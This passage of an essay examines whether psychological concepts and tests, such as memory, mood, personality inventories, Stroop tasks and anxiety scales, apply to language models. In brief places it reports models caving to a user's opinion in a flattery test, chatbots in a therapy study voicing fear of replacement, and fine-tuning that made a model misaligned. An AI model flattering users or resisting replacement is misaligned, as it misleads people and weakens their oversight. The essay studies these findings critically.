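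| What the model kept between turns | Games passed, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2 to 12 per cent |
| The public conversation and all its reasoning | 82 to 98 per cent |
| The public conversation and a private note, rewritten every turn | 76 to 100 per cent |

The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. The weights were the same in all three conditions, so whether a model could keep a secret depended mainly on what the software did with the model's text.

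Keeping the text was not always enough. In a second task, each model played a patient with a hidden illness while a medical student asked about symptoms. Qwen3 32B passed 12 per cent of these games without its reasoning and only 16 per cent with it. Its pass rate was low partly because it often gave the illness away. With its reasoning, the smaller GPT-OSS model improved from 2 to 66 per cent.

The same problem appeared in commercial products when Baldelli and colleagues tried them in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY" as its secret word. On the next turn, the user asked whether the word contained an A, and the model answered no because its reasoning now gave the word as "JUNGLE". The first choice was no longer in the context, which explains the answer without a motive to lie.

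### From one conversation to the next

A conversation does not change the model's weights, so once it ends, it has no further effect on the model unless the product saves something. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude has no episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and probably no sense of being the same self over time. They find it very hard to imagine being conscious for a short conversation and then switching off. The second premise of the objection is therefore correct for passing states.

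But tendencies can last without anything passing between conversations. Llama 2 favoured the answer labelled "(B)" across separate conversations because the preference was in its weights. Many human traits also seem not to need memory of particular events. A generous woman doesn't have to recall her last gift to give another, and people who lose the ability to form new memories often remain recognisably themselves. The objection therefore doesn't rule out traits in models, though whether questionnaires can measure them is a separate question.

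Tendencies in the weights last only until the developer replaces the weights, which it can do without changing the model's name. In the number test, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 0, the August version 1.085 and the November version 0 again, so a psychologist's description of "GPT-4o" from August would have been wrong by November. If the developer makes a new version by training the old weights further, some tendencies may carry over directly. If the new version starts from random weights, any resemblance must come from similar data and training.

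### What each notion needs

The objection's first premise is that psychology explains behaviour by lasting states. This is truer of some psychological notions than others, so the objection does not apply equally to all of psychology.

| Notion | What has to last in a person | Nearest thing in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a sentence | The earlier words or their gist, for seconds | The text in the context and the activations computed from it |
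| Working memory | A few items, for seconds or minutes | Activations that attention can retrieve, and any written reasoning the software keeps |
| Mood | A disposition that colours unrelated activities, for hours or days | The tone and content of the conversation so far |
| Habit | A learned response, for months or years | A tendency in the weights, such as favouring "(B)" |
| Personality | Broad tendencies, for years and across situations | Tendencies in the weights, together with the character the prompt sets up |
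| Attachment | A bond with one particular person, often for years | Saved notes about a user, if the product keeps any |
| Trauma | The effects of an event, long after it is over | Changes to the weights from harmful training data |
| Development | Changes that build on earlier ones, from infancy onward | The training of a single model |

The everyday practice of asking how a person would understand a prompt is in the top row, so the objection barely applies to it. The comparison is still imperfect, because the limits of human memory shape how people understand language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) describes the "Now-or-Never bottleneck", a limit models don't have, which forces people to compress what they hear or read almost immediately, before it fades. The paper also cites evidence that people do worse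 on a language task when they cannot reread the prompts, which closes the accuracy gap an earlier study had found between people and models. A reader with the page in front of her is therefore a better guide to how a model will handle a long, tangled instruction than a listener who hears it once.

Other parts of psychology also need a state to last only as long as an answer. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than if nobody had mentioned bears. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the models' internal representations more often than when they gave no instruction, but less often than when they told the models to think about it. Trying to suppress the concept may have contributed little to this, since merely mentioning it sometimes had almost as strong an effect as telling the models to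 focus on it. Still, a psychologist could study the effect in a model without assuming that anything outlasts the conversation.

The objection begins to matter with mood. Within a conversation, a model can have something that plays part of the role of a mood, since an emotional exchange can move its activations away from the Assistant's usual region. (It is a further question whether a model's representations of emotion last even from one sentence to the next.) But a person's mood also affects how they treat people who had nothing to do with its cause, while a model's quarrel with one user has no effect on how it treats the next.

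Trauma and development are even harder to apply to models. A horrifying conversation doesn't change the weights unless a developer later trains on it. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misaligned is a little like an experience with lasting effects, but brief retraining reversed nearly all of the misalignment, and people rarely recover from trauma that easily. Anyone who attributes a chatbot's evasive answer to how earlier users treated it has to show that those conversations reached its training data or its notes.

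### Do saved notes amount to a continuing state?

Many chat products now save facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can also write plans and progress reports to read back later. In such products, information passes from one conversation to the next, so the second premise, as stated, is false of them. A defender of the objection could reply that only text about a state passes on, and that the state itself is gone.

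Huang and colleagues call written reasoning and external memory a bypass, because they turn a problem of memory into one of processing text. They compare this to using a calculator, which makes arithmetic trivial, though schools still test whether pupils can do it themselves. This is a fair point about what the network can do unaided. But someone who wants to predict what a product will do next week should count the notes it uses as part of the product.

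Notes seem to be enough for commitments to persist. Having chosen "planet" as the secret word in Hangman mostly means answering every guess as that word requires, and a model with the word in its notes can do this. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to regard writing tokens and reading them back as one way a model computes with its workspace. On that view, there is no sharp line between the model's thinking and its notes.

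However, the notes have to contain the right information. Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, and models using them passed only 0 to 14 per cent of the Hangman games, no better than without them. After several guesses, one system, Mem0, had saved the user's guess of *h* and limit of six lives, but not the secret word, because the word had never appeared in the conversation. Results also varied when the model chose when to update its notes. With the simplest kind of note, Qwen3 32B passed 12 per cent of games this way, compared with 92 per cent when the software made it update the note on every turn.

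A mood is harder to write down. Suppose a product saves the note "The user insulted me on Monday", and the model's answers on Tuesday are colder. A person who reads the same line in her diary may find that she is no longer angry, or that she is angrier than the line suggests, because the diary is only one trace of what happened. The model has no other trace. It infers from the note how the Assistant would behave, as it would from a line in a story. If a developer swapped the notes of two users, the model would be cold to the polite user instead, and nothing in its weights would correct the error. The note preserves information about Monday, and the model produces any resentment on Tuesday anew from that information.

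Attachment does worse on this test, because a bond is with one particular person. A product that remembers a user's birthday and her sister's name may behave as an attached friend would, which is enough to make predictions for some purposes. But the model has only the notes and the text in front of it, so if someone else logged in to her account and wrote as she does, the supposed bond would extend to the impostor just as readily. People can also mistake an impostor for a friend, but their bond is still with the real friend.

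### Copies and pauses

In *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, the philosopher Robert Long lists several ways models differ from people. Models did not evolve by natural selection and usually have no bodies. They exist in separate episodes, and people can pause them, restart them, copy them and run the copies in parallel. They also learned language first, whereas humans can have experiences without putting them into words. Long argues that these differences should affect how we theorise about models, though he does not think they show by themselves that models have or lack any particular human-like trait.

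A company may run thousands of conversations on the same weights at once. In one, a user may be insulting the Assistant while in another someone is planning a wedding with it, so there is no single answer to what mood Claude is in. We would have to attribute a passing state, such as a mood, to a particular conversation, whereas a tendency in the weights is common to all of them.

Human feelings change with time. Someone who receives an apology a month after an insult may have calmed down or grown more bitter, so knowing how long she has waited helps us predict her reply. Unless the software adds the date, a model's context is the same whether the user apologises a minute or a month after the insult in the same conversation, so the probabilities of its possible replies are the same too. If the user deletes the insult before continuing, the model will respond as if it had never happened.

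## Experiments and questionnaires borrowed from psychology

A language model is a convenient experimental subject because, once an insult is deleted from its context, it answers as if the insult had never happened. A trick question is new to a person only once, so a psychologist who wants to test a different wording has to recruit a second group and hope that the two groups are alike. With a model, she can start every trial from the same blank context, change one word, and see how the distribution of answers shifts.

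A thousand runs of one model all sample the same weights, and Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against analysing them as if they came from a thousand participants. The model may also have learned the test during training, and clearing the context would not remove it from the weights.

Psychologists study people mainly through self-reports and experiments, and Hagendorff and colleagues think that only experiments suit models well. In a self-report, the subject describes herself, for example by rating how far she agrees with "I am an extrovert". In an experiment, the researcher sets up a situation in which a subject with a certain capacity would behave differently from one without it, then infers from the behaviour whether the subject has the capacity. An experiment doesn't rely on the subject's insight into herself, which is questionable even in people. A model's self-reported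 score may also hold for only one prompt.

Either kind of test should be reliable, meaning it gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. It also needs construct validity, meaning good evidence that it measures what it is named after. A test can be reliable without measuring the right thing, like a bathroom scale that always shows 60 kilos.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

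Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what she does on a given occasion. An accountant who can add may still add up a column wrongly late at night. Similarly, a model can fail a test of a capacity it has, perhaps because the instructions were confusing. It can also pass by finding a shortcut that doesn't require the capacity.

How far a pass should raise our confidence depends on the ratio

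$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{capacity})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no capacity})}$$

Suppose that 95 per cent of models with the capacity pass a test, but 80 per cent of models without it also pass by using a shortcut. The ratio of the two pass rates is about 1.2, so a pass is very weak evidence of the capacity. If a control question cuts the second rate to 10 per cent, the ratio rises to 9.5. Similarly, if the instructions are so unclear that half of the capable models fail, along with 90 per cent of the others, the ratio of the failure rates is about 0.56, and a failure is only weak evidence against the capacity. Much of the skill in experimental psychology lies in designing controls, and Hagendorff and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt that skill as well as the tests.

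### Decision biases that faded

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz studied how GPT-3 made decisions and found some of the same biases that people show. However, Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases were frequent in the earlier generation of models but had largely disappeared from the newer one.

Perhaps the models got better at reasoning. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, gave an example on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast: "Julia has two sisters. How many sisters does her brother Martin have?" A model that answers immediately is very likely to say two, but one that first reasons in writing can notice that Julia is also Martin's sister and answer three. People who answer quickly make the same mistake, and a model that takes more steps can avoid it for much the same reason that a careful person does.

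The other possible explanation is contamination, the presence of a test or a close copy of it in the training data. Many researchers have copied their questions word for word from published psychology papers. A model could learn the bias from text by people who fell for a question, or the right answer from a textbook that explains the trick. So we can learn little from a model's answer to a famous question, whether it is right or wrong.

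Hagendorff and colleagues recommend keeping the structure of a problem but changing its wording, characters and order of events. They also recommend testing many versions, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. For some tasks, software can generate new items for every run.

But new items don't solve every problem. The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) reports on a study in which models showed belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who was not involved in the study, told the newspaper that such similarities are hard to interpret. Training rewards models for predicting human language, so they might share some principle with the human mind or might only have learned to imitate it. The difference matters mainly to people who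 want to use models to study human reasoning.

### False beliefs and a change of preposition

False-belief tests show how much a small change to an item can matter. GPT-3 did poorly on these tests, but in 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 did as well as a six-year-old. He had written new stories, so GPT-4 could not have memorised his exact items.

Other researchers made small changes to the task that reverse the right answer. Lin's examples include making the container transparent and having someone trustworthy tell the character the truth. Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a result from Shapira and colleagues in which GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent of the answers right when the object was in a box and none right when it was on a box. An object on a box is in plain view, so a character who comes back into the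 room should know where it is.

A model that had lost track of the story would presumably guess and get some answers right, so GPT-4, which scored zero, seems to have gone on answering the familiar version. This suggests that at least part of its earlier success came from recognising the type of story.

People misread altered versions of familiar questions too. Carroll asked Sripada whether a man who is 500 feet from a car wash and wants his car washed should walk there or drive. Models tend to say that he should walk, and Sripada admitted that he had been about to say the same. One slip in conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers should also give the altered stories to people as a control. If many human readers also overlooked the change from "in" to "on", a model's failure would be better evidence of careless reading than of an inability to work out what a character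 believes.

GPT-4 is an old model. In a larger comparison, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with downloadable weights and compared the results with human data from earlier studies. On the false-belief stories, the models got 77.2 per cent right on average, against 98.3 per cent for people. All but three of the models answered without writing out any reasoning first, so the leading systems of 2026 may well do better.

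### Red crayons and the Stroop test

Some experiments set a habit against an instruction. The best known is the Stroop test, which Sutton describes in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, an article for the University of Michigan. Participants see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. If the word "red" is in blue ink, the habit of reading pulls them towards saying "red". Psychologists call such a trial incongruent, and call a trial congruent when the word and the ink match.

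Sripada's laboratory made a version for Gemma 2B, a small base model. The text reads "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", and the model's habit is to continue with "red". The researchers add a rule at the start that swaps red and blue, which makes "blue" the right answer. According to Sripada, the model shows the same congruency effects as people. Fine-tuning that strengthens the habit has the expected effect. A very long rule, which would also burden a person, lowers performance only when the rule and the habit conflict. His team also reports finding separate pathways in the network for the habit and the rule.

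Sripada had assumed that evolution built the division between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking into the brain. He now believes it can arise just from learning to predict. His account in the interview is informal, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. But *Signatures of human-like processing* (2025) offers related evidence from inside the network. In cases where people would feel torn between two answers, models seemed to favour the wrong one at first, before the final layer. Measurements of this process also improved predictions of how people handle the same items, compared with using the model's final output alone.

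Some of the resemblance is unsurprising, because any system with a strong habit will probably do worse when an instruction opposes it, as drivers do when they rent a car with the indicator on the other side. A congruency effect alone is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is like ours.

A more specific effect, such as conflict adaptation, would be better evidence. People do better on an incongruent trial when the previous trial was also incongruent. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* tested 13 models that process images as well as text, and 12 behaved consistently with this pattern. The exception was the best performer, which may have had no room to improve. But a model may still have the previous trial in its context and could be using it as a worked example, which would not require human-like control.

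An effect can also have the same direction in people and models but differ greatly in size. In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, people's accuracy on a Stroop test fell by about 5 percentage points, from 97.6 per cent on congruent trials to 92.5 per cent on incongruent ones. The models' accuracy fell by about 37 points, from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent, so a developer who relied on the human figures would greatly underestimate how many extra errors conflict causes in the models. The two tests were not quite the same, because the models saw a written label in place of coloured ink.

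Newer systems have also struggled with conflict. Digital Today's *ChatGPT, Claude stumble in attention test, raising questions for AGI* describes a study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which one model's accuracy was around 76 per cent for lists of up to 20 items but fell to 24 per cent for lists of 40. The researchers reported only limited improvement in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Few people who can do the task with 20 words would fail with 40, so the human analogy is a poor guide to when a model will fail.

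### Memory tests with nothing to remember

In the *n*-back test, a participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. If *n* is two and the letters are G, V, g, the correct answer for the last letter is "match". Psychologists use the test to study working memory, because people have to keep updating their memory of the last few letters.

The models in Hou and colleagues' comparison did not need to remember the earlier letters, which stayed in the context. They still labelled 32.8 per cent of ordinary non-matching letters as matches, compared with 7.1 per cent for people. Both groups made this mistake more often with lures, letters that had appeared recently but at the wrong distance. A researcher who looked only for that effect would have concluded that the models behave like people, and would have missed how much more often they mislabelled ordinary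 letters.

Some of the errors may come from misunderstanding the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examines this possibility with the *n*-back test, and Hou and colleagues cite it as showing that models can fail because they are confused about the task, not because they lack the capacity to do it. One of its methods was to take the model through demonstrations before the test. Psychologists usually give human participants a practice round for the same reason.

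In a test of digit span, the models repeated nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, and people 32.7 per cent. But when the task was to repeat three digits backwards, the models succeeded 61.1 per cent of the time and people 96.1 per cent. Both versions test how much a person can hold in mind. A model with the digits in its context only has to copy them in the forward version and rearrange them in the backward version, so the test does not measure the same thing in models as it does in people.

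Hou and colleagues also checked whether psychologists' categories are useful for models. They sorted the 13 tasks into five groups, including working memory, cognitive control and social reasoning. If "working memory" named a real ability in models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help predict its score on a third. When they tested this on model families left out of the calculations, the groups gave no reliable advantage over random groups of the same sizes. The scores did have something in common, but it was closely tied to model size.

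### One questionnaire item, asked several ways

Suppose a questionnaire asks a model to rate "I am an extrovert" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the model answers 4. To find out what the 4 means, the researcher can start by reversing the wording to "I am an introvert". If *x* is the rating of the original statement and *y* the rating of the reversed one, the usual score for extraversion is

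$$\frac{x + (6 - y)}{2}$$

A consistent extrovert might answer 4 and 2, which gives a score of 4. A model that answers 4 to both has agreed with two opposite statements, but its score of 3 suggests average sociability. Lin cites work in which models did agree with both, and Meyer and colleagues found the same tendency across a whole inventory. The average doesn't reveal this contradiction, so the researcher should also look at *x* + *y*, which is 6 for a consistent respondent and 8 for this model.

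Next, she can reverse the scale so that 1 means "strongly agree". A respondent with a settled view should now answer 2 to the original statement. If the model still answers 4, it may just tend to pick that number. Lin reports that models' trait profiles changed when researchers reversed the order of the options or labelled them with letters instead of numbers. Oh and Demberg found a similar sensitivity to format in moral dilemmas.

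She should also repeat the original question in fresh contexts. At a temperature of zero, the model will nearly always give the same answer, but this is a weak kind of reliability because the setting removes chance. At a higher temperature, the answers may spread over several options, and a single answer of 4 would then summarize them poorly.

It is important to ask each question in a new conversation, because otherwise the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. A model that has called itself an extrovert will tend to answer later questions as an extrovert would. Lin considers this consistency a property of the conversation, not evidence of a trait.

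Poor reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything else. If a test has reliability $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the observed correlation between its scores and any other measure cannot exceed $\sqrt{r}$. Lin gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, for which the limit is about 0.63. A good human inventory, repeated after eight weeks, has a reliability between 0.76 and 0.84.

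### Do the scores last?

Personality traits last, so a personality test for models should give similar results on different dates. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a Big Five inventory every two weeks for about four months. Its scores stayed stable across two versions of the model. But Bodroža and colleagues (2024) found that stability over time varied a lot between models, questionnaires and traits. A model may also give stable answers without having a lasting trait, because it has read a popular inventory many times and learned which answers usually go with it.

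*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, three times at each temperature setting, to test stability across settings rather than dates. Scores on two of the main personality inventories hardly changed, while scores for symptoms of anxiety and depression varied much more. The paper points out that traits are also steadier than symptoms in humans. But each prompt contained a whole questionnaire, so some of the consistency may come from models matching their later answers to their earlier ones.

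The paper limits its claims to patterns of answers, but it warns in its introduction that models may pass on traits such as narcissism to users. That worry makes sense only if the questionnaire answers are evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversation, which the paper deliberately does not assume in its definition of "personality".

The paper also found high neuroticism in almost all its models, which conflicts with earlier findings that models tend to score unusually low on neuroticism and high on agreeableness. The models, the language and the questionnaires all differed, so each result may be accurate for its own set-up. But there is no good reason to prefer one result over the other as an answer to whether chatbots are neurotic.

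### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Some researchers, including Serapio-García and colleagues, interpret trait scores as signs of behavioural patterns that a model has internalised. Part of the evidence for this view comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), although the paper ultimately argues against it. The study compared six base models with post-trained versions of the same models. The post-trained versions' answers varied about 40 per cent less on the Big Five. Their scores on different traits were also related in ways seen in people. Higher self-rated conscientiousness went with higher self-rated self-control, and higher self-rated neuroticism went with lower self-control. This pattern was weaker and less consistent in the base models.

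Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict what models do. They used 12 post-trained models, from small ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. In a gambling game, a model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a test of flattery, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social stereotypes and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

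Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that human studies predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The larger models did somewhat better, and Qwen3-235B reached 82 per cent, the only result clearly above chance. With 12 models, one such result could be luck.

These figures are weaker evidence against traits than they appear. To score each model, Han and colleagues tested whether its self-ratings and behaviour varied together over 27 runs with different prompts, temperatures and random draws. In people, the link between extraversion and risk-taking is found by comparing different individuals. If a model had a perfectly fixed trait, its self-ratings would vary only by chance and would not predict its behaviour, so it would score about 50 per cent, the same as a model with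 no traits. The researchers also pooled the models and still found few consistent links, but 12 models is a very small sample for personality research.

Their last experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the trait. They told the models to be agreeable, using lists of words describing an agreeable person, and then tried to predict from the results which answers came from models given this instruction. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in flattery multiplied them by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The result for flattery varied somewhat with the wording of the instruction, but the effect was always small. An instruction to show self-control also changed the models' self-reports without reliably changing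 how they gambled.

Personas can affect behaviour, since fine-tuning on bad advice changed what models did as well as how they described themselves. As in the *MindShift* study, the persona description nearly contains the answers to the questionnaire, but it gives the model much less guidance on whether to give way on a moral dilemma. Lin mentions a similar contrast. Models' trait scores had some connection with how human raters saw the personality in a creative story, but mostly little connection with how users saw the model during practical tasks. Questionnaires may therefore predict how a model will write a character better than they predict how it will do a job.

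### Stronger claims need stronger evidence

Lin combines these problems in what he calls a dual-validity framework. One half comes from psychological testing and concerns what a score means. The other comes from experimental design and concerns whether the researcher's change caused the difference in results. How much evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. The false-belief test can illustrate the four levels.

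| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a useful tool | It can pick out stories in which a character is mistaken | Agreement with human judges, including when the prompt changes |
| The model shows a pattern of behaviour | It keeps track of characters' beliefs in short stories | Reliable results, controls for shortcuts, and evidence that the test measures belief-tracking |
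| The model's answers match those of a group of people | It makes the same errors as six-year-olds | All of the above, plus a match with data from real children that survives changes in wording |
| The model works the way people do | It infers beliefs by the same steps | All of the above, plus evidence about the processes inside the network |

Many disputes about machine psychology arise because people use evidence for a claim in one row of the table to support a claim in a lower row. GPT-4's score of 97.5 per cent on the original box story might have justified using the model to sort similar stories, but not concluding that it understands other minds. Sripada's claim belongs in the bottom row. He accepts that counting similarities in behaviour won't settle it, and his interventions inside the network are the right kind of evidence, though others will have to repeat them on larger models.

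### If the test fails, is there no trait?

A personality inventory could fail all these checks either because the model has no lasting traits or because it has traits that this inventory can't detect. Lin compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The reading stops at the top of the scale, although the water has a definite temperature.

Models do have some lasting tendencies. Hagendorff and colleagues cite work in which models showed persistent styles of play in cooperation games, and researchers can use persona vectors to measure a tendency from a model's activations without questioning it. It is less clear that these tendencies group together as they do in humans. "Extraversion" is a useful word because talkative people also tend to be assertive and to seek company. If talkative models are no more assertive than quiet ones, the word is of little use for describing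 models, even if each tendency is stable. Psychologists' groupings of mental abilities did no better than random groupings in Hou and colleagues' data, so researchers can't assume that human groupings of traits apply to models either.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends keeping the core idea of a trait, removing wording that only makes sense for humans, and basing the test on a model's observable behavior. For conscientiousness, a researcher could give several models a hundred small programming tasks each and record whether they run the tests before saying they have finished, and whether they report any steps they skipped. She would then check whether the models that do one also tend to do the other, and whether the pattern holds under a new system prompt. Finally, she would check whether it predicts behavior outside the test, such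 as how often a model invents references in research summaries. Until she had shown that it does, "checks its work" would be a safer name than "conscientiousness". To compare models with people, she would first have to show that the same score means the same thing for both.

The tasks would need careful wording. Lin notes that if a prompt leaves the task vague, a model may do something the researcher did not intend, such as calculating expected values when she wanted to measure its aversion to risk. But if the prompt tells the model to be thorough, the test mainly measures whether it follows instructions.

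## Emotions and clinical scales

The GAD-7 is a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for anxiety. It asks how often seven problems, such as "trouble relaxing", have bothered the patient over the last two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 21. Mild anxiety starts at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15. A chatbot can fill in the form, but at the start of a conversation it has no last two weeks to look back on, so it isn't obvious what its answers describe.

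The word "emotion" adds to the confusion because it can mean four different things. A chatbot that writes "I'm worried about your chest pains" is using emotional words. Its network may also represent worry internally, as a pattern in its activations that corresponds to the concept. That representation may affect behaviour, for example by making the chatbot press the user harder to see a doctor. Finally, the chatbot may feel worry, which is what most people mean when they ask whether it is really worried.

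Emotional words are the easiest for a language model to produce. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4 wrote many more negative messages and fewer positive ones when researchers told it to mimic an anxious state. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash play people with conditions such as depression and generalised anxiety, then fill in the questionnaires for those conditions. Every character scored in the severe or clinical range. The researchers wanted simulated patients for safety tests, so they took the high scores as a sign that the model had acted well.

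### Three chatbots in therapy

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Luxembourg told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and asked them questions from a list written for human patients. They did not tell the models to be ill. Gemini described pre-training as waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, its later trainers as "Strict Parents", and its safety corrections as "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". Grok expressed frustration at "invisible walls". ChatGPT was more guarded but described shame about its mistakes. Claude repeatedly declined the role, said it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user's wellbeing.

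The chatbots then took a long series of clinical questionnaires, and the format made a large difference to their scores. In its extended thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 80 on a worry scale, the maximum, when the questions came one at a time, and 16, the minimum, when they came in one message. Gemini 3.0 Pro's GAD-7 score instead rose from 15 to 19 when the questions came together.

The July 2026 version of the paper also reports four controlled experiments, none of which included Claude. They cover 525 sessions and 7,600 coded records; 6,600 of the records are written answers, and the rest concern the GAD-7. In one experiment, the researchers held 25 sessions in each of four interview styles. In every style, the models answered the same 13 open questions and then the seven GAD-7 items one by one.

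| Interview style | What the opening prompt told the model | Mean GAD-7 score | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | It is a client and can fully trust its therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | It is a client and will restate its answers in a "less catastrophic way" | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | It is a respondent and should avoid "emotional reassurance language" | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary | It should say so if claiming to have feelings would be misleading | 0.00 | 0% |

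The neutral average reflects a total of one point across all 25 sessions. The boundary average excludes one session in which the model declined to answer the items. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models correctly named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognising a test does not by itself lead a model to give healthy answers.

The researchers can't show that the warm interview uncovered distress that the other styles hid, because they have no sign of distress from outside the interview. A human patient may also admit more to a kind doctor than to a brisk one, but the interview styles differed in much more than warmth. The cognitive therapy prompt implies that the model's views are catastrophic before it has expressed any, and after each answer the therapist asked it to find something that sounded like a "global negative belief". The boundary prompt comes close to an instruction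 to score zero.

### Where the stories come from

Khadangi and colleagues say in their subtitle that the method reveals "internal conflict", but they are more careful in the text. There they define an "alignment conflict schema" as a recurring pattern in what the models write, organised around the tension between being useful and being constrained. They make no claim about suffering or about anything inside the network. They argue that the pattern is too stable to be just a role the models adopt in response to a therapist's wording.

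Their main evidence is that the same themes recurred. When each question was asked in a fresh conversation, the models produced 96 per cent as many themes as in continuous sessions, so the models weren't just elaborating on their own earlier answers. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist. A mid-session message stating that the client felt no shame and did not see evaluation as punishment did not measurably reduce the themes. The researchers acknowledge that this message may have sustained the themes by mentioning them.

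However, the count of themes mixes emotional content with plain facts. The eleven themes include shame and fear of replacement, but also training and limits, which any accurate description of a chatbot would mention. When the researchers told the models to write about themselves in the third person and without emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers. Limits or constraints still appeared in 99 per cent of the answers and explicit mentions of training in 60 per cent, and the total theme count hardly changed. So the themes that persist are largely a true account of how chatbots are made, while those that sound like a disorder depend on the prompt.

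Role-play would explain both parts. The prompts named the product, as in "You are the client as ChatGPT", and included questions about its earliest days, its failures and the people who evaluate it. An actor improvising that scene would probably treat training as the childhood and the evaluators as the parents. This also fits the theory that the Assistant is a character that a network produces.

The material for the role probably comes from public writing, including writing about AI. Gemini claimed a "specific memory" of a "100 Billion Dollar Error" involving the James Webb telescope. That error appeared in a 2023 advertisement for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and newspapers reported that the company's share price then fell. Gemini could not have remembered the event, but it could have learned about it from the coverage. The three companies' chatbots also mentioned the themes in very similar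 proportions. Drawing on similar text would explain this, although similar training methods could too.

A role built from public writing therefore best explains the clinical language. Training for both helpfulness and caution may still create a conflict that affects what models do, but this study measured neither the networks' activations nor the models' performance at work. Assigning the models other identities, as Khadangi and colleagues suggest, would be a useful next step. If ChatGPT told Gemini's story about the telescope when a prompt named it Gemini, the story would clearly belong to the role.

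### Frightening text before a questionnaire

Other researchers have tried to create anxiety in a model and then measure it. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, started with twelve models and kept the six whose answers to an anxiety questionnaire stayed consistent when the questions were reworded and the options reordered. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write passages of about 100 words on something that made them anxious, and neutral passages about a fact. Then they put one of these passages before each questionnaire item.

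All six models scored higher after anxious passages than after neutral ones, and four of the six also scored higher than they did with no passage. The exceptions were GPT-3, which averaged 3.09 out of 4 after anxious passages and 3.14 with no passage, and Falcon 40B, which averaged 3.16 and 3.21. Both already had high scores with no passage, and they were the only two models that had not been post-trained using human feedback.

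Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the passages affected a later task. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a taxi on Uber, and the model was asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text didn't include the answer, so the researchers counted choosing either person as biased. According to the paper's abstract, more anxious text led to more bias.

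The results give that claim only weak support. In an analysis that controlled for the anxiety score, an anxious passage multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 compared with no passage, and a neutral passage multiplied them by about 2.0. Most of the increase therefore came from having any passage at all. Bias was slightly higher after passages that produced higher anxiety scores (a coefficient of 0.08, p = 0.02), so the emotional content may have added a little. GPT-4 and Claude 1 did not show this link, but the bias test had leaked into GPT-4's training data and perhaps into Claude's. Developers replaced all these models long ago.

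Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues also tried treatment in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025). Traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety, and mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its starting level. The traumatic story was still in GPT-4's context when the exercise arrived, so the model was continuing a text that contained both, even though the same change in a person would look like a partial recovery. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study lists the effect on performance in other tasks among the open questions.

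These experiments show that emotional text changes the emotional words a model writes next, as we would expect from a system that predicts text. Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to an emotion.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

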